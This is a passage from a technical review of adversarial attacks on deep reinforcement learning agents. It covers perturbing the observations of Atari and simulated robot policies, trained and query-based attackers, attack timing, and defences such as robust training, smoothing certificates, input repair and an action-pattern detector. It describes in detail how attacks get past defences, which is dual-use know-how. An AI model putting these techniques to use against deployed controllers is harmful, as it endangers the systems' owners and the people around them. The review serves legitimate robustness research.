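|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

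The trained adversaries reduced the return the most on all four robots. On HalfCheetah and Ant, they pushed it below zero, which none of the simpler attacks did. Zhang and colleagues observed that Robust Sarsa made these robots stop moving, while SA-RL made them run the wrong way. One would expect this advantage from an adversary that plans ahead.

Neither method found anything similar on Walker2d, where the lowest return, 804 under PA-AD, is still well above the near-zero return of an immediate fall. A lower return may be impossible at a bound of 0.05, or the training may have missed a better attack. The HalfCheetah results show that training can miss one, because the agent's return was about 300 points higher under PA-AD than under SA-RL, even though both methods are optimal in theory.

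### Results on Atari

On Atari, Sun and colleagues averaged their results across 1,000 episodes, a hundred times as many as Tekgul and Marchal. The "lowest Q" column is for an attack that steers the victim towards the action with the lowest $Q$. This attack isn't possible against A2C.

| Victim and game | ε | No attack | FGSM | FGSM with momentum | Lowest Q | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
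| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 | – | 353 | 44 |

SA-RL reduced reward about as little as random noise did, presumably because it had too many numbers to learn. PA-AD brought the DQN victims on Pong and Road Runner to the lowest possible score. The standard deviation on Pong rounds to zero, so almost all of the 1,000 matches must have ended 21–0 or very close to it. This is strong evidence that one adversary can reliably minimise one victim's reward.

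It is weaker evidence that training will produce such an adversary. In a separate test of one of PA-AD's settings, apparently on the same Pong victim, the default value gave an average of −19 with a standard deviation of 2, and six other values gave between −18 and −20.

PA-AD's lead over simpler attacks also varies a lot. On Seaquest it is only 33 points, and the standard deviation between episodes is more than 800. PA-AD and the simpler attack are therefore indistinguishable there, even after 1,000 episodes each. The A2C victim on Pong won some points under every attack. It draws its actions at random, so it sometimes makes the right move even when the adversary has made that move unlikely.

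A realistic adversary couldn't use these Atari attacks as they stand. Like FGSM, they alter the whole stack of frames, which requires write access to memory. Most of the perturbations would also be lost in rounding to 8 bits, because the bound is less than half a grey level in 11 of the 13 combinations of victim and game that Sun and colleagues report. They did test an A2C victim on Bank Heist at a bound of one grey level, where PA-AD reduced its score from 1,228 to 436 and FGSM reduced it to 972. At three grey levels, PA-AD reduced the score to 284, which is a heavy loss, though the victim still kept 23% of its original score.

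### Computing during play and practising beforehand

A trained adversary has little to compute during play. Neither paper gives a time per step, so these estimates rely on other measurements. On the robots, SA-RL's network is about the same size as the victim's, which took roughly 0.1 ms to respond in Tekgul and Marchal's tests. PA-AD has to run the director and compute a gradient, so it should take slightly longer than FGSM. Both methods should fit easily within the time budget. But against agents with robust training, Sun and colleagues gave PA-AD's actor 30 gradient steps. If each step took as long as FGSM, the attack would take more than twice the budget on Pong.

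The training takes far more time. Sun and colleagues trained each Walker2d adversary for 2 million steps, which took 1.9 hours for SA-RL and 1.5 hours for PA-AD on a graphics processor. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the training requires at least 2,000 episodes, with a reset after each. At the robot's normal speed, 2 million steps would take about 4.4 hours of continuous walking. The PA-AD adversaries for DQN victims trained for 5 million frames, nearly as many as the 6 million used to train the victims.

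One training run seldom produces a strong adversary. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries with different settings against each victim and reported the lowest return. For PA-AD on the robots, Sun and colleagues reported the strongest of 50 adversaries. They also tried 216 combinations of settings on Walker2d. Only one SA-RL adversary brought the return below 2,000, and most did hardly any damage, leaving it between 4,000 and 4,500. About a fifth of the PA-AD adversaries brought it below 2,000. An attacker who trained a single SA-RL adversary with arbitrary settings would therefore probably get a useless attack, and would need more practice episodes to find out.

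Practising on a copy doesn't break the ban on resets, but the attacker needs a working simulator of the task that returns the rewards. Tekgul and Marchal's adversary has only a copied network and a single recorded episode. Without a simulator, training 100 adversaries on a physical robot would take more than 18 days of walking, not counting the time to pick the robot up after each fall.

SA-RL doesn't need the victim's weights, but under these conditions that helps an attacker less than it seems. Without the weights, an attacker can't build a copy of the victim, so they must train the adversary on the victim itself or obtain an identical one. If they train on the victim, somebody has to reset it thousands of times, and its owner would see it fail throughout the training.

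### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), which He and colleagues presented in February 2026, also takes the past into account. It uses a transformer, a network that reads sequences, to look at the last 5, 10 and 20 steps, including the perturbations it has already added. The researchers argue that earlier attacks fail because each perturbation ignores the previous ones. Theory gives this only limited support, because if the state describes the situation completely and the victim responds only to that state, an optimal adversary doesn't need the history either. Knowing the history may still make a good attack easier to learn.

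AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks. For each recorded perturbation it estimates the *advantage* $A$, which measures how much more damage the perturbation did than is usual in that state. It then uses the weighted value

$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|},$$

which can never exceed $1/\lambda$ in size, so that a few wild estimates don't dominate the training. During play, AAT predicts the highest advantage available in the current state and generates a perturbation to match. He and colleagues compared it with other attacks on Breakout, averaging over ten runs. TSGE is another attack that uses reinforcement learning.

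| Victim | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | TSGE | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 46 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 54 | 15 | 8.2 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 48 | 25 | 6.0 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 66 | 34 | 6.9 |

AAT was the most consistent attack, removing about 98% of the score from all four victims, although TSGE did equally well against DQN. The comparison with PA-AD is less convincing, because FGSM beat PA-AD against every victim here, whereas Sun and colleagues found PA-AD much stronger than FGSM on Breakout. Unlike Sun and colleagues, He and colleagues limit the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, and their FGSM seems to take several steps. Either difference could reverse the order, so one paper's ranking may not hold in another.

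AAT can improve on a good attack, but it needs recordings of one to learn from. On Seaquest, a DQN victim normally scored 2,385. AAT reduced this to 360 after learning from 20,000 episodes in which FGSM had removed more than 80% of the reward, but only to 2,326 after learning from the same number of episodes of random attacks. He et al. consider this training data easy to collect, since an attacker can watch the victim's actions and rewards during an attack. That is reasonable if the attacker has a copy of the victim, but an attacker with access only to the live victim would first have to carry out thousands of successful attacks on it.

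They also attacked agents in a football simulation. Gradient attacks such as FGSM often made the player lose control of the ball, while AAT tended to make the player pass to an opponent. This result and the robots running backward both suggest that a trained attack can find worse outcomes than stopping the victim from doing its job.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, remove the separate training of the adversary. Their aim is to train robust agents, which usually means training agent and adversary in turn, at the cost of twice as many steps in the environment. They prove that the adversary's value function is the agent's value function under attack with the sign reversed, so one can serve for both. They also replace the strict bound with a penalty on perturbations that stray from a chosen distribution $p$. If the penalty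 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight $\alpha$, and one ignores an extra term that rewards randomness, the best adversary shows the input $\hat s$ with probability

$$\nu(\hat s|s)\ \propto\ p(\hat s|s)\,\exp\Big(-\frac1\alpha\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,Q(s,a)\Big).$$

The formula evaluates the victim's response to the false input $\hat s$ by its value in the true state $s$, whereas lowering $V(s+r)$ does not. $Q$ is also defined for an attack that continues, so the adversary takes later steps into account.

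An attacker might use the same idea to run fewer practice episodes. In principle, the attacker can learn this $Q$ from stored steps of play and a copy of the policy, without running a new episode for each change to the adversary. But the stored steps would need to include many bad actions and their consequences, and one episode of a competent victim contains few of these.

### Changing the action instead of the observation

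Some adversaries, like the one in Russo and Proutiere's study, change the victim's action instead of its input. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this by infecting the actuator, the part that carries out the action, or by altering control signals sent over Bluetooth. They also trained a network for this kind of attack. Sun and colleagues point out that what their director learns could also be used to attack actions directly.

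Replacing an agent's actions is a different capability from changing its observations, and in one respect a much greater one. The adversary doesn't have to fool a network, doesn't need the victim's weights or access to its memory, and isn't limited by any $\varepsilon$ on the input. They only need a policy that plays as badly as possible, which they can train in the ordinary way with the reward reversed. Success with such an attack is therefore no evidence that small changes to observations can do the same damage.

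An attack on observations can affect the return only through the actions the victim chooses, so it can't push the expected return lower than an optimal adversary with full control of those actions could. On Walker2d, where the rules set no minimum return, training a policy to earn as little as possible would help show how far the victim's return of 804 under PA-AD is from the lowest the robot can get.

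## Tests in which the adversary knows less or attacks less often

Nearly all the attacks described so far rely on the victim's weights or a copy of the victim to practise on, and they alter almost every input. Researchers have also tested adversaries who know less or attack less often.

### Attacking a substitute agent

An adversary without the victim's weights can train their own agent on the same task, compute perturbations against it, and add them to the victim's input. The attack works if the perturbations *transfer*, meaning that those made for one network also mislead another. Huang and colleagues tried this in 2017, and some of Korkmaz's perturbations transferred even between agents for different games.

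A substitute that imitates the victim should resemble it more closely than one trained independently. Xiao and colleagues recorded the victim's $Q$ values for many states, trained a second network to reproduce them, and ran FGSM on that network. On the driving simulator TORCS, with perturbation bounds of 0.05 and 0.1, the resulting perturbations did more damage than those from an independently trained agent. But most outsiders can't observe $Q$ values, only actions such as which way a Pong agent moves its paddle.

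Other evidence on substitutes, such as CopyCAT's preliminary trial and the questionable Q\*bert scores from He and colleagues, is thin.

### Estimating the gradient by querying the victim

An adversary who can feed inputs to the victim and read its output scores doesn't need a substitute. They can estimate the gradient by *finite differences*, raising and lowering one input value at a time and comparing the losses:

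$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{\ell(s+\delta e_i)-\ell(s-\delta e_i)}{2\delta},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for input value $i$ and 0 for the rest, and $\delta$ is a small step. Each value takes two queries, so one frame of 84 by 84 pixels takes 14,112. A stack of four would take 56,448.

Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of queries by using the fact that large gradients cluster in parts of an image. Their method tests a random sample of pixels, keeps those with a large gradient, tests their neighbours, and repeats. Ten rounds took about 1,200 queries per frame, and a hundred rounds took about 6,000. Each pixel takes two queries, so 1,200 queries cover less than a tenth of the frame. On TORCS, the shortened method did about as much damage as the full one.

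Even the shortened method is far too slow to run live. The DQN victim on Pong takes about 0.4 ms to answer a query, so roughly 40 queries fit in the 16.3 ms time budget. The full method would take 5.6 seconds per frame and the shortened one between 0.5 and 2.4 seconds. Xiao and colleagues mark both as too slow in their table, although they write in their discussion that the methods can run faster than FGSM.

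A more basic problem is that a live victim acts on every input it receives. At fifteen decisions a second, 14,112 queries would take almost 16 minutes, and the game would have moved on after the first. The adversary therefore needs a second copy of the victim that it can query outside the game. Xiao and colleagues suggest that consumer products might provide one. Someone who owned such a copy could do all the querying beforehand and prepare a single perturbation for the whole episode. Estimating the gradient for twelve frames would take about 169,000 queries, or a little over a minute at 0.4 ms each. On TORCS, one perturbation averaged from gradients estimated without the victim's weights did nearly as much damage as one averaged from exact gradients.

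The copy would have to output its score for every action, though. If it output only the chosen joystick move, nearly every query would return the same answer, because slightly changing one pixel almost never changes the move. A robot's torques vary continuously, so the actions alone might be enough for attacking a robot.

*SEBA* (2025) describes an attacker who makes fewer queries by training a model of the environment and a substitute $Q$ function, then practising largely on simulated play. It reports stronger attacks on Atari and MuJoCo tasks than existing methods, including those that use the victim's weights. An adversary who has the weights can always ignore them, so the earlier attacks that used them must have used them badly.

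### Eavesdropping on the victim

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study an adversary that can neither query the victim nor use its training environment. The adversary can alter the frames the victim receives but otherwise only eavesdrops. Their example is a vehicle that sends camera images to a server over a wireless network and receives commands through a separate channel, which may be encrypted. The adversary uses what it overhears to train a *proxy*, a network that predicts something related to the victim's task, and then runs FGSM on the proxy.

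| Signals the adversary overhears | What the proxy predicts | Damage compared with a substitute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | The next frame | Usually less, about equal on Breakout |
| Frames and rewards | Future reward | Usually needs a larger bound to match |
| Frames and actions | The victim's action | About equal in all four games |

The victims were DQN and PPO agents playing Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. An adversary that observed the victim's actions but had no access to its environment did almost as well as one using a substitute agent trained in that environment. The experiment didn't include an adversary with the victim's weights, so it doesn't measure the full effect of the adversary's limited knowledge.

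The result for frames alone is more surprising, because this adversary doesn't know the victim's goal or available actions. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the success on Breakout to the game's predictability. The current frame determines everything in the next one except the victim's move, so a network that predicts the next frame has to learn how the victim plays.

In these tests, a multi-step attack with momentum was no better than plain FGSM, probably because the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the proxy. This suits a live adversary, who has time for only one step. However, these attacks alter the whole stack of frames, as other FGSM attacks do.

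The adversary also has to observe the agent for a long time. Inkawhich and colleagues trained each proxy for 2.5 million iterations on batches of 64 states, drawn from a store of 100,000 that they refilled after every 30 passes. If an iteration means one batch, this takes about 5.3 million states, or four days of continuous play at fifteen decisions a second. Tekgul and Marchal's adversary has the agent's weights and needs to observe only one episode. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) also predict an agent's future actions from its past behaviour, and report high accuracy without any knowledge of the agent or its training.

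### An attack built from recordings of safe behaviour

In the 2026 experiments by Fan and colleagues, the attacker learns from only twenty recorded episodes, which may come from a different controller than the one it attacks. The targets are controllers trained by *safe reinforcement learning*, which maximises reward while keeping a second total, the *safety cost*, below a limit. The safety cost rises when the robot breaks a rule, for example by leaving its permitted area or going too fast. The attacker tries to raise this cost without knowing the rules.

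The attacker trains three small networks. The first, $f$, learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and an action. The second, $\hat\pi$, is the attacker's own controller, trained in a copy of the task. The third, $\hat c$, learns to score observations from the recordings close to −1 and observations from the attacker's controller close to +1. The attacker then trains the controller again, penalising high scores. Training takes two rounds of 6,000 steps each, compared with the 2 million steps that a single PA-AD adversary needed on Walker2d.

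During the attack, the attacker reads the true observation $o_t$ and looks for the perturbation

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \hat c\big(f(o_t,\ \hat\pi(o_t+\delta))\big).$$

The false reading $o_t+\delta$ goes only into the substitute controller, while $f$ uses the true observation to predict the effect of the resulting action. This avoids the weakness of attacks that lower the critic's estimate. However, the attacker looks only one step ahead, and $\hat c$ has learned to distinguish the recordings from the behaviour of a briefly trained controller, which could be clumsy without being dangerous. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing the two is not the same as recognising a violation.

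The tests covered two car tasks and two drone tasks in the Bullet simulator and one map in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with three bounds for each. The bounds ran from 0.05 to 0.2 on three of the Bullet tasks, from 0.01 to 0.05 on the fourth, and from 0.003 to 0.007 on MetaDrive. The bounds are in raw sensor units, so they aren't comparable across tasks. The attack caused a higher safety cost than every other attack with the same access, such as random noise, in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and bound. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that use the victim's own critics.

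Each control step requires 25 gradient updates, but Fan and colleagues do not report how many milliseconds these take. FGSM took about 0.3 ms on the simulated walking robots, so 25 gradients would take 7.5 ms. Their gradients each pass through three networks rather than one, so the updates may take two or three times as long. That would exceed the walking robots' 7.9 ms budget but might be fast enough for a controller that acts twenty times a second.

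### Higher safety cost, but seldom lower reward

An earlier version of the paper tested a similar attack on other tasks. A four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line had an average safety cost of 78 without an attack. The attack raised this to about 500 at a bound of 0.1, while the cost stayed below 150 under attacks that used the victim's gradients. For a ball that had to circle inside a boundary, the attack raised the cost from 0 to about 70 at a bound of 0.2. Fan and colleagues describe the returns as comparable to normal.

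They also ran two versions of an existing attack that maximises safety cost, one guided by the true rules and the other by a score learned from recordings. The table gives the range of average returns across four bounds.

| Task | Bounds | No attack | Guided by learned score | Guided by true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.05–0.3 | 92 | 22–64 | 110–414 |
| Ball, running | 0.01–0.2 | 1,369 | 1,431–1,635 | 1,640–1,957 |
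| Ant, position limit | 0.01–0.1 | 2,066 | 2,061–2,064 | 2,064–2,069 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.01–0.1 | 1,398 | 1,387–1,422 | 1,390–1,420 |

The return fell substantially only in the circling task with the learned score, where the victim kept about a quarter of its normal return at a bound of 0.1. It broke no rules at that bound, so the attack failed at its aim of making the victim break them. When the attack used the true rules instead of the learned score, the same victim earned more than four times its normal reward at the loosest bound. The safety limit restricts what a controller can earn, so an attack that makes a robot dangerous may raise its reward.

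The attacker's copy of the task gives rewards, so they could replace $\hat c$ with an estimate of the reward the victim would lose. Fan and colleagues didn't try this. Their experiments show that recordings can be enough to steer an unknown controller, but not how low its return could go.

The earlier version also derives an upper limit on the safety cost under attack. For the ant with a speed limit, Fan and colleagues calculated cost limits between 179 and 238, above the observed costs of 42 to 141. But the derivation assumes that the change in the victim's action has practically no effect on the score, even though a false reading can do harm only by changing the action. The agreement with the experiment therefore does little to guarantee that the limit holds.

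### Attacking only when the choice matters

An adversary loses little by skipping the moments when the victim's choice hardly matters. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this into a rule. At every step, the adversary calculates how strongly the victim prefers its favourite action to its least favourite,

$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a|s)-\min_a\pi(a|s),$$

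and attacks only if $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. For a DQN, softmax first turns the $Q$ values into probabilities. When the adversary does attack, they use the Carlini–Wagner method to push the victim towards its least favourite action.

Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C victims on five Atari games with perturbations of about 0.007. On average, attacking in 25% of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking in all of them. They found this rate by trying many thresholds for when to attack and taking the lowest rate at which the two returns matched. A real adversary would have to find a good threshold in practice episodes, or guess.

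Attacking less often can do more damage. In the earlier two-state example, the victim's $Q$ values are 2 and −1 in state 1, so $c=0.905$. In state 2 they are 2 and −10, so $c$ is almost exactly 1. With $\beta=0.95$ the adversary waits for state 2 and inflicts −10, but with $\beta=0.9$ they attack in state 1 and end the episode at −1. The higher $\beta$ works better here because the more damaging mistake happens to come with the stronger preference, not because the rule involves planning ahead.

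Calculating $c$ takes one pass through a copy of the network, which is easily fast enough for real time. The attack itself is too slow because it uses Carlini–Wagner, and it also needs write access to the victim's memory. Combining the rule with an FGSM perturbation of the newest frame would be fast enough and wouldn't need that access, but it would probably be weaker.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested a timing rule for an adversary who only eavesdrops. One proxy predicts the next frame for every possible action, and another estimates the future reward from each predicted frame. The adversary attacks when these estimates differ widely. This worked much better than attacking at random moments, but not as well as Lin and colleagues' rule applied to a substitute agent.

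Lin and colleagues also built an "enchanting" attack, which lures the victim to a chosen state. At each step, a planner compares 2,000 possible action sequences using a network that predicts future frames, and the adversary forces the first action of the best sequence. In three of the five games, the attack brought the victim to the target more than 70% of the time when the target was less than 40 steps away. Lin and colleagues measured success by how closely the final screen matched the target, rather than by the return. Planning 40 steps ahead would require at least 80,000 predicted frames per decision, so the attack could not run in real time.

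### One pixel in about 1% of the frames

*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests an adversary that doesn't know the victim's weights but can query it for its action probabilities. The adversary changes only a few pixels and attacks only when the victim is confident. Confidence is measured by the entropy of the action probabilities, which is low when one action is much more probable than the others. When the adversary attacks, a genetic algorithm proposes pixel positions and brightnesses, combines and mutates the best proposals, and stops when the victim would choose a different action.

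On Breakout, changing a single pixel in an average of six frames out of 535 reduced a DQN victim's score from 224 to 13.7. With four pixels and a looser threshold, the other three Breakout victims, trained with PPO, A2C and the related algorithm ACKTR, scored zero. On Q\*bert, changing two pixels per attacked frame reduced a DQN victim's score from 10,000 to 0.

The 1% figure depends partly on the game. Qu and colleagues report that the player in Breakout has five lives and loses one for each missed ball, so six attacked frames come to about one per life. So few attacks could hardly have the same effect in Freeway, where the victim quickly recovers from a wrong move. The attacked pixels can also change from black to white, which is 100 times the bound of 0.01 used in most of the Atari experiments. It is therefore unclear whether limiting the adversary to a bright dot in six frames is stricter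 than limiting it to a faint pattern in every frame.

The search takes up to 400 queries per attacked frame. At 0.4 ms each, 400 queries take 160 ms, about ten times the time limit on Pong. Starting from the perturbation that worked on the previous attacked frame sped up the search considerably, and in some cases that perturbation worked again without any search. Qu and colleagues also point to medical uses, such as choosing treatment for sepsis, where time may pass between the input and the action. An adversary there could have time for all 400 queries.

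### Short windows instead of scattered moments

An adversary that attacks at scattered moments must be able to interfere at any point in the episode. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider this unrealistic and limit the adversary to a short run of consecutive steps. On simulated MuJoCo robots, their attack was as effective as attacks spread over separate steps. They also found situations where attacking only at scattered key moments did not degrade the robot's performance enough.

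A likely reason is that a robot can correct a single bad action more easily than a Pong agent can recover a missed ball. Walker2d's policy sets new torques every 8 ms, so the effect of one false reading may be gone a step or two later, while several in a row can tip the robot over. Timing rules developed for Atari may therefore pick the wrong moments to attack robots. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes a separate timing method for continuous control and argues that the earlier rules lack a theoretical basis. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead criticises attacks that perturb every state for ignoring how effects build up over time.

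The timing of the attack window also limits how much reward the adversary can take away. The Walker2d agent that Zhang and colleagues attacked earned 4,472 points when left alone, or about 4.5 per step over a full episode. If a short attack topples it at step 500, it has already collected more than 2,000 points. If the adversary has only one window, the agent collects about 4.5 more points for every step the adversary waits for a more vulnerable moment.

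## Tests against defended agents

Nearly all the victim agents discussed so far learned in undisturbed environments and had no defences. An owner who expects interference can train the agent differently or add a program that checks its input or behaviour.

### Training the victim to act alike on nearby inputs

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that an adversary can do little damage if no permitted perturbation shifts the victim's action probabilities far. They also built a training method on this result, usually known as SA-MDP after their framework. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

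$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)+\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

For each state $s$, the trainer searches $B(s)$ for the input on which the policy behaves most differently than it does on $s$, and $D$ measures that difference. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much the penalty counts against reward.

A DQN has no action probabilities, so its penalty uses action values. If $a^*$ is the victim's preferred action in $s$, the penalty grows with

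$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],$$

which is positive whenever some permitted input makes another action look better than $a^*$. Suppose $a^*$ leads its closest rival by 0.2 and the adversary can shift the gap by 0.56, as in the earlier illustration for Pong. The expression then equals 0.36. Training can push it below zero by widening the lead, or by making the network respond less to small changes.

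Tekgul and Marchal downloaded DQN agents trained in this way at a bound of 1/255 (one grey level) and attacked them at larger bounds. The table gives average returns over ten episodes. It omits UAP-S, which is identical to UAP-O here because these agents see one frame at a time.

| Game | ε | No attack | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.01 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
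| Pong | 0.02 | 21 | −14.6 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −21 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.6 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Freeway | 0.02 | 30 | 29.8 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 30 |
| Freeway | 0.05 | 30 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

The defended Pong agent won every match 21–0 at a perturbation bound of 0.01, where undefended agents had lost 21–0. These perturbations were two and a half times as strong as those it had trained against. At 0.02, or five grey levels, the universal attacks almost completely reversed the result. The experiment didn't include any bounds between 0.01 and 0.02, so it doesn't show where in that range the defence fails.

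The Freeway agent resisted the attacks much better. It kept at least 29.4 of its 30 points at 0.02 and about 21 at 0.05, so no attack came close to the minimum of zero. The mean and spread at 0.05 are identical for UAP-O and OSFW(U), which could happen if both perturbations made the agent repeat a single action. If that action was moving forward, the chicken would still cross fairly often.

The defended agents are harder to compare with the undefended ones because they see only one frame at a time. This leaves an adversary 7,056 numbers to alter instead of 28,224, but it also makes FGSM a realistic attack, as it was on the simulated robots. Seeing one frame doesn't protect an agent by itself. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, an ordinary PPO agent that also saw single frames of Pong lost 21–0 to a PGD attack limited to changes of one grey level.

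Tekgul and Marchal mention in a footnote that training with a larger bound, which might have fixed the weakness at 0.02, produced agents that played poorly. Even with a bound of one grey level, the defended agent scored 30 on Freeway, compared with 34 for the ordinary one.

SA-MDP training also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep the same action under every perturbation within the training bound. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on double DQN agents trained with SA-MDP and found perturbations below 1/255 that changed the preferred action, but didn't report how much return they removed. An agent can make occasional wrong moves and still win, so the finding is compatible with the perfect scores in the table.

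Korkmaz also compared the perturbations that fool ordinary and defended agents. Those that fool defended agents contain less fine detail and more broad, smooth variation in brightness. In a second test, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and measured how much value the victim lost by choosing its action from the altered image. Robust training removed some sensitive spots and created new ones elsewhere. On Freeway, the ordinary agent's sensitive pixels lay where the agent moves, while the defended agent's formed a regular grid.

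### Guarantees against attacks nobody has tried

A defended agent's high score may only mean that the attacks were weak. A few methods give a guarantee that covers every attack within a bound. One of them, policy smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation after the adversary has altered it. Suppose that without an adversary the noisy agent reaches a certain return with probability $p$. Let $B$ be the total length of the adversary's perturbations, meaning the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the whole episode. The probability of reaching that return under attack is then at least

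$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The noise makes altered and unaltered observations hard to tell apart, so they can't lead to very different results. If $p$ is 0.99, an adversary with $B=\sigma$ can't bring it below 0.91, and one with $B=2.3\sigma$ can't bring it much below one half.

These are small budgets for an Atari game. At $\sigma=0.1$, the noise is already about 25 grey levels. Changing every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame by 0.01 gives a perturbation of length 0.84, or $8.4\sigma$, which reduces the guaranteed probability practically to zero. The guarantee stays at 0.91 over 1,000 altered frames only if the adversary changes each pixel by no more than about 0.00004, a hundredth of a grey level. The simulated robots have far fewer inputs, but changing all 17 readings of Walker2d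 by 0.05 for 1,000 steps still gives a perturbation of total length 6.5, and noise with a standard deviation that large would obscure the readings.

CROP, another method based on smoothing, can certify individual actions as well as a minimum return. Such guarantees rule out very faint attacks. A bound of 0.01 is far outside the range they cover, so they can't be used to judge an agent that keeps 21 points at that bound.

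### Repairing the input

Visual Foresight, a defence from 2017, leaves the victim's policy unchanged and checks the frames the victim receives. A second network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and the victim's actions. The defence then compares the victim's action values for the predicted frame with those for the observed one. If they differ by more than a threshold, it treats the observed frame as altered and has the victim act on the prediction.

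Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt this defence for their own DQN agents. Their version predicts every fourth frame from the three before it. Without an attack, the defended agents scored 21 on Pong and 32 on Freeway.

| Game | ε | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.01 | 21 | −19.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 21 | −19.7 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 21 | −20 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −21 |
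| Freeway | 0.01 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
| Freeway | 0.02 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 4.4 |
| Freeway | 0.05 | 32.6 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 0 |

The Visual Foresight defence stopped FGSM completely, but OSFW(U) defeated the defence almost completely at every perturbation bound in Pong and at the two larger bounds in Freeway. An adversary who knew about the defence could choose OSFW(U). This attack probably works better because its universal perturbation is already present in the earlier frames, so the frame predicted from them may contain it too and match the observed frame. FGSM produces a new pattern for each frame, which can't be predicted from earlier ones.

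At 0.01, the defence raised the victim's return against UAP-S from −21 to 0.7, recovering about half of what the attack had removed. This doesn't support Tekgul and Marchal's claim that the defence is effective against UAP-S because it can recover the victim's return. In a separate count, the same defended victim lost none of its ten matches against UAP-S. A Pong match can't end in a draw, so the victim would have won all ten, for an average return of at least 1. The two results therefore can't come from the same ten complete matches.

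Other defences filter every input instead of looking for suspicious ones. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tests three filters on a DQN agent driving in simulated motorway traffic. One adds random noise, another is an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce normal inputs), and the third uses principal component analysis to keep only the main patterns of variation. FGSM reduced the agent's average reward from 30.6 to 5.9. Each filter alone raised it only to about 7, but averaging the outputs of all three raised it to 18.4. In an easier task, merging into traffic, averaging the three outputs raised the reward from 2.9 to 11.5, close to the normal 11.9.

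Mohan and colleagues calculated the FGSM perturbation on the victim's network without the filters. An adversary with white-box access could include the filters in the gradient calculation, which would be straightforward because principal component analysis is linear and the autoencoder is a small network. The reward of 18.4 was therefore obtained with an adversary who didn't know about the defence, and an informed adversary could probably lower it further.

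### Watching the victim's actions

Tekgul and Marchal also built a detector, AD³, that monitors the victim's actions rather than the images it receives. In normal play some actions tend to follow others, and a constant attack disturbs this pattern. AD³ first counts how often each action follows each other action over 12 episodes without an attack. It then uses another 24 attack-free episodes to measure how far a single episode normally departs from these frequencies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and sets its threshold from the result.

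During a real episode, AD³ keeps a running count and compares it with the normal count. Early counts are unreliable, so in Pong it ignores the first 400 steps. After that, it raises an alarm if the divergence between the two stays above the threshold, apparently for at least 90% of a 200-step window.

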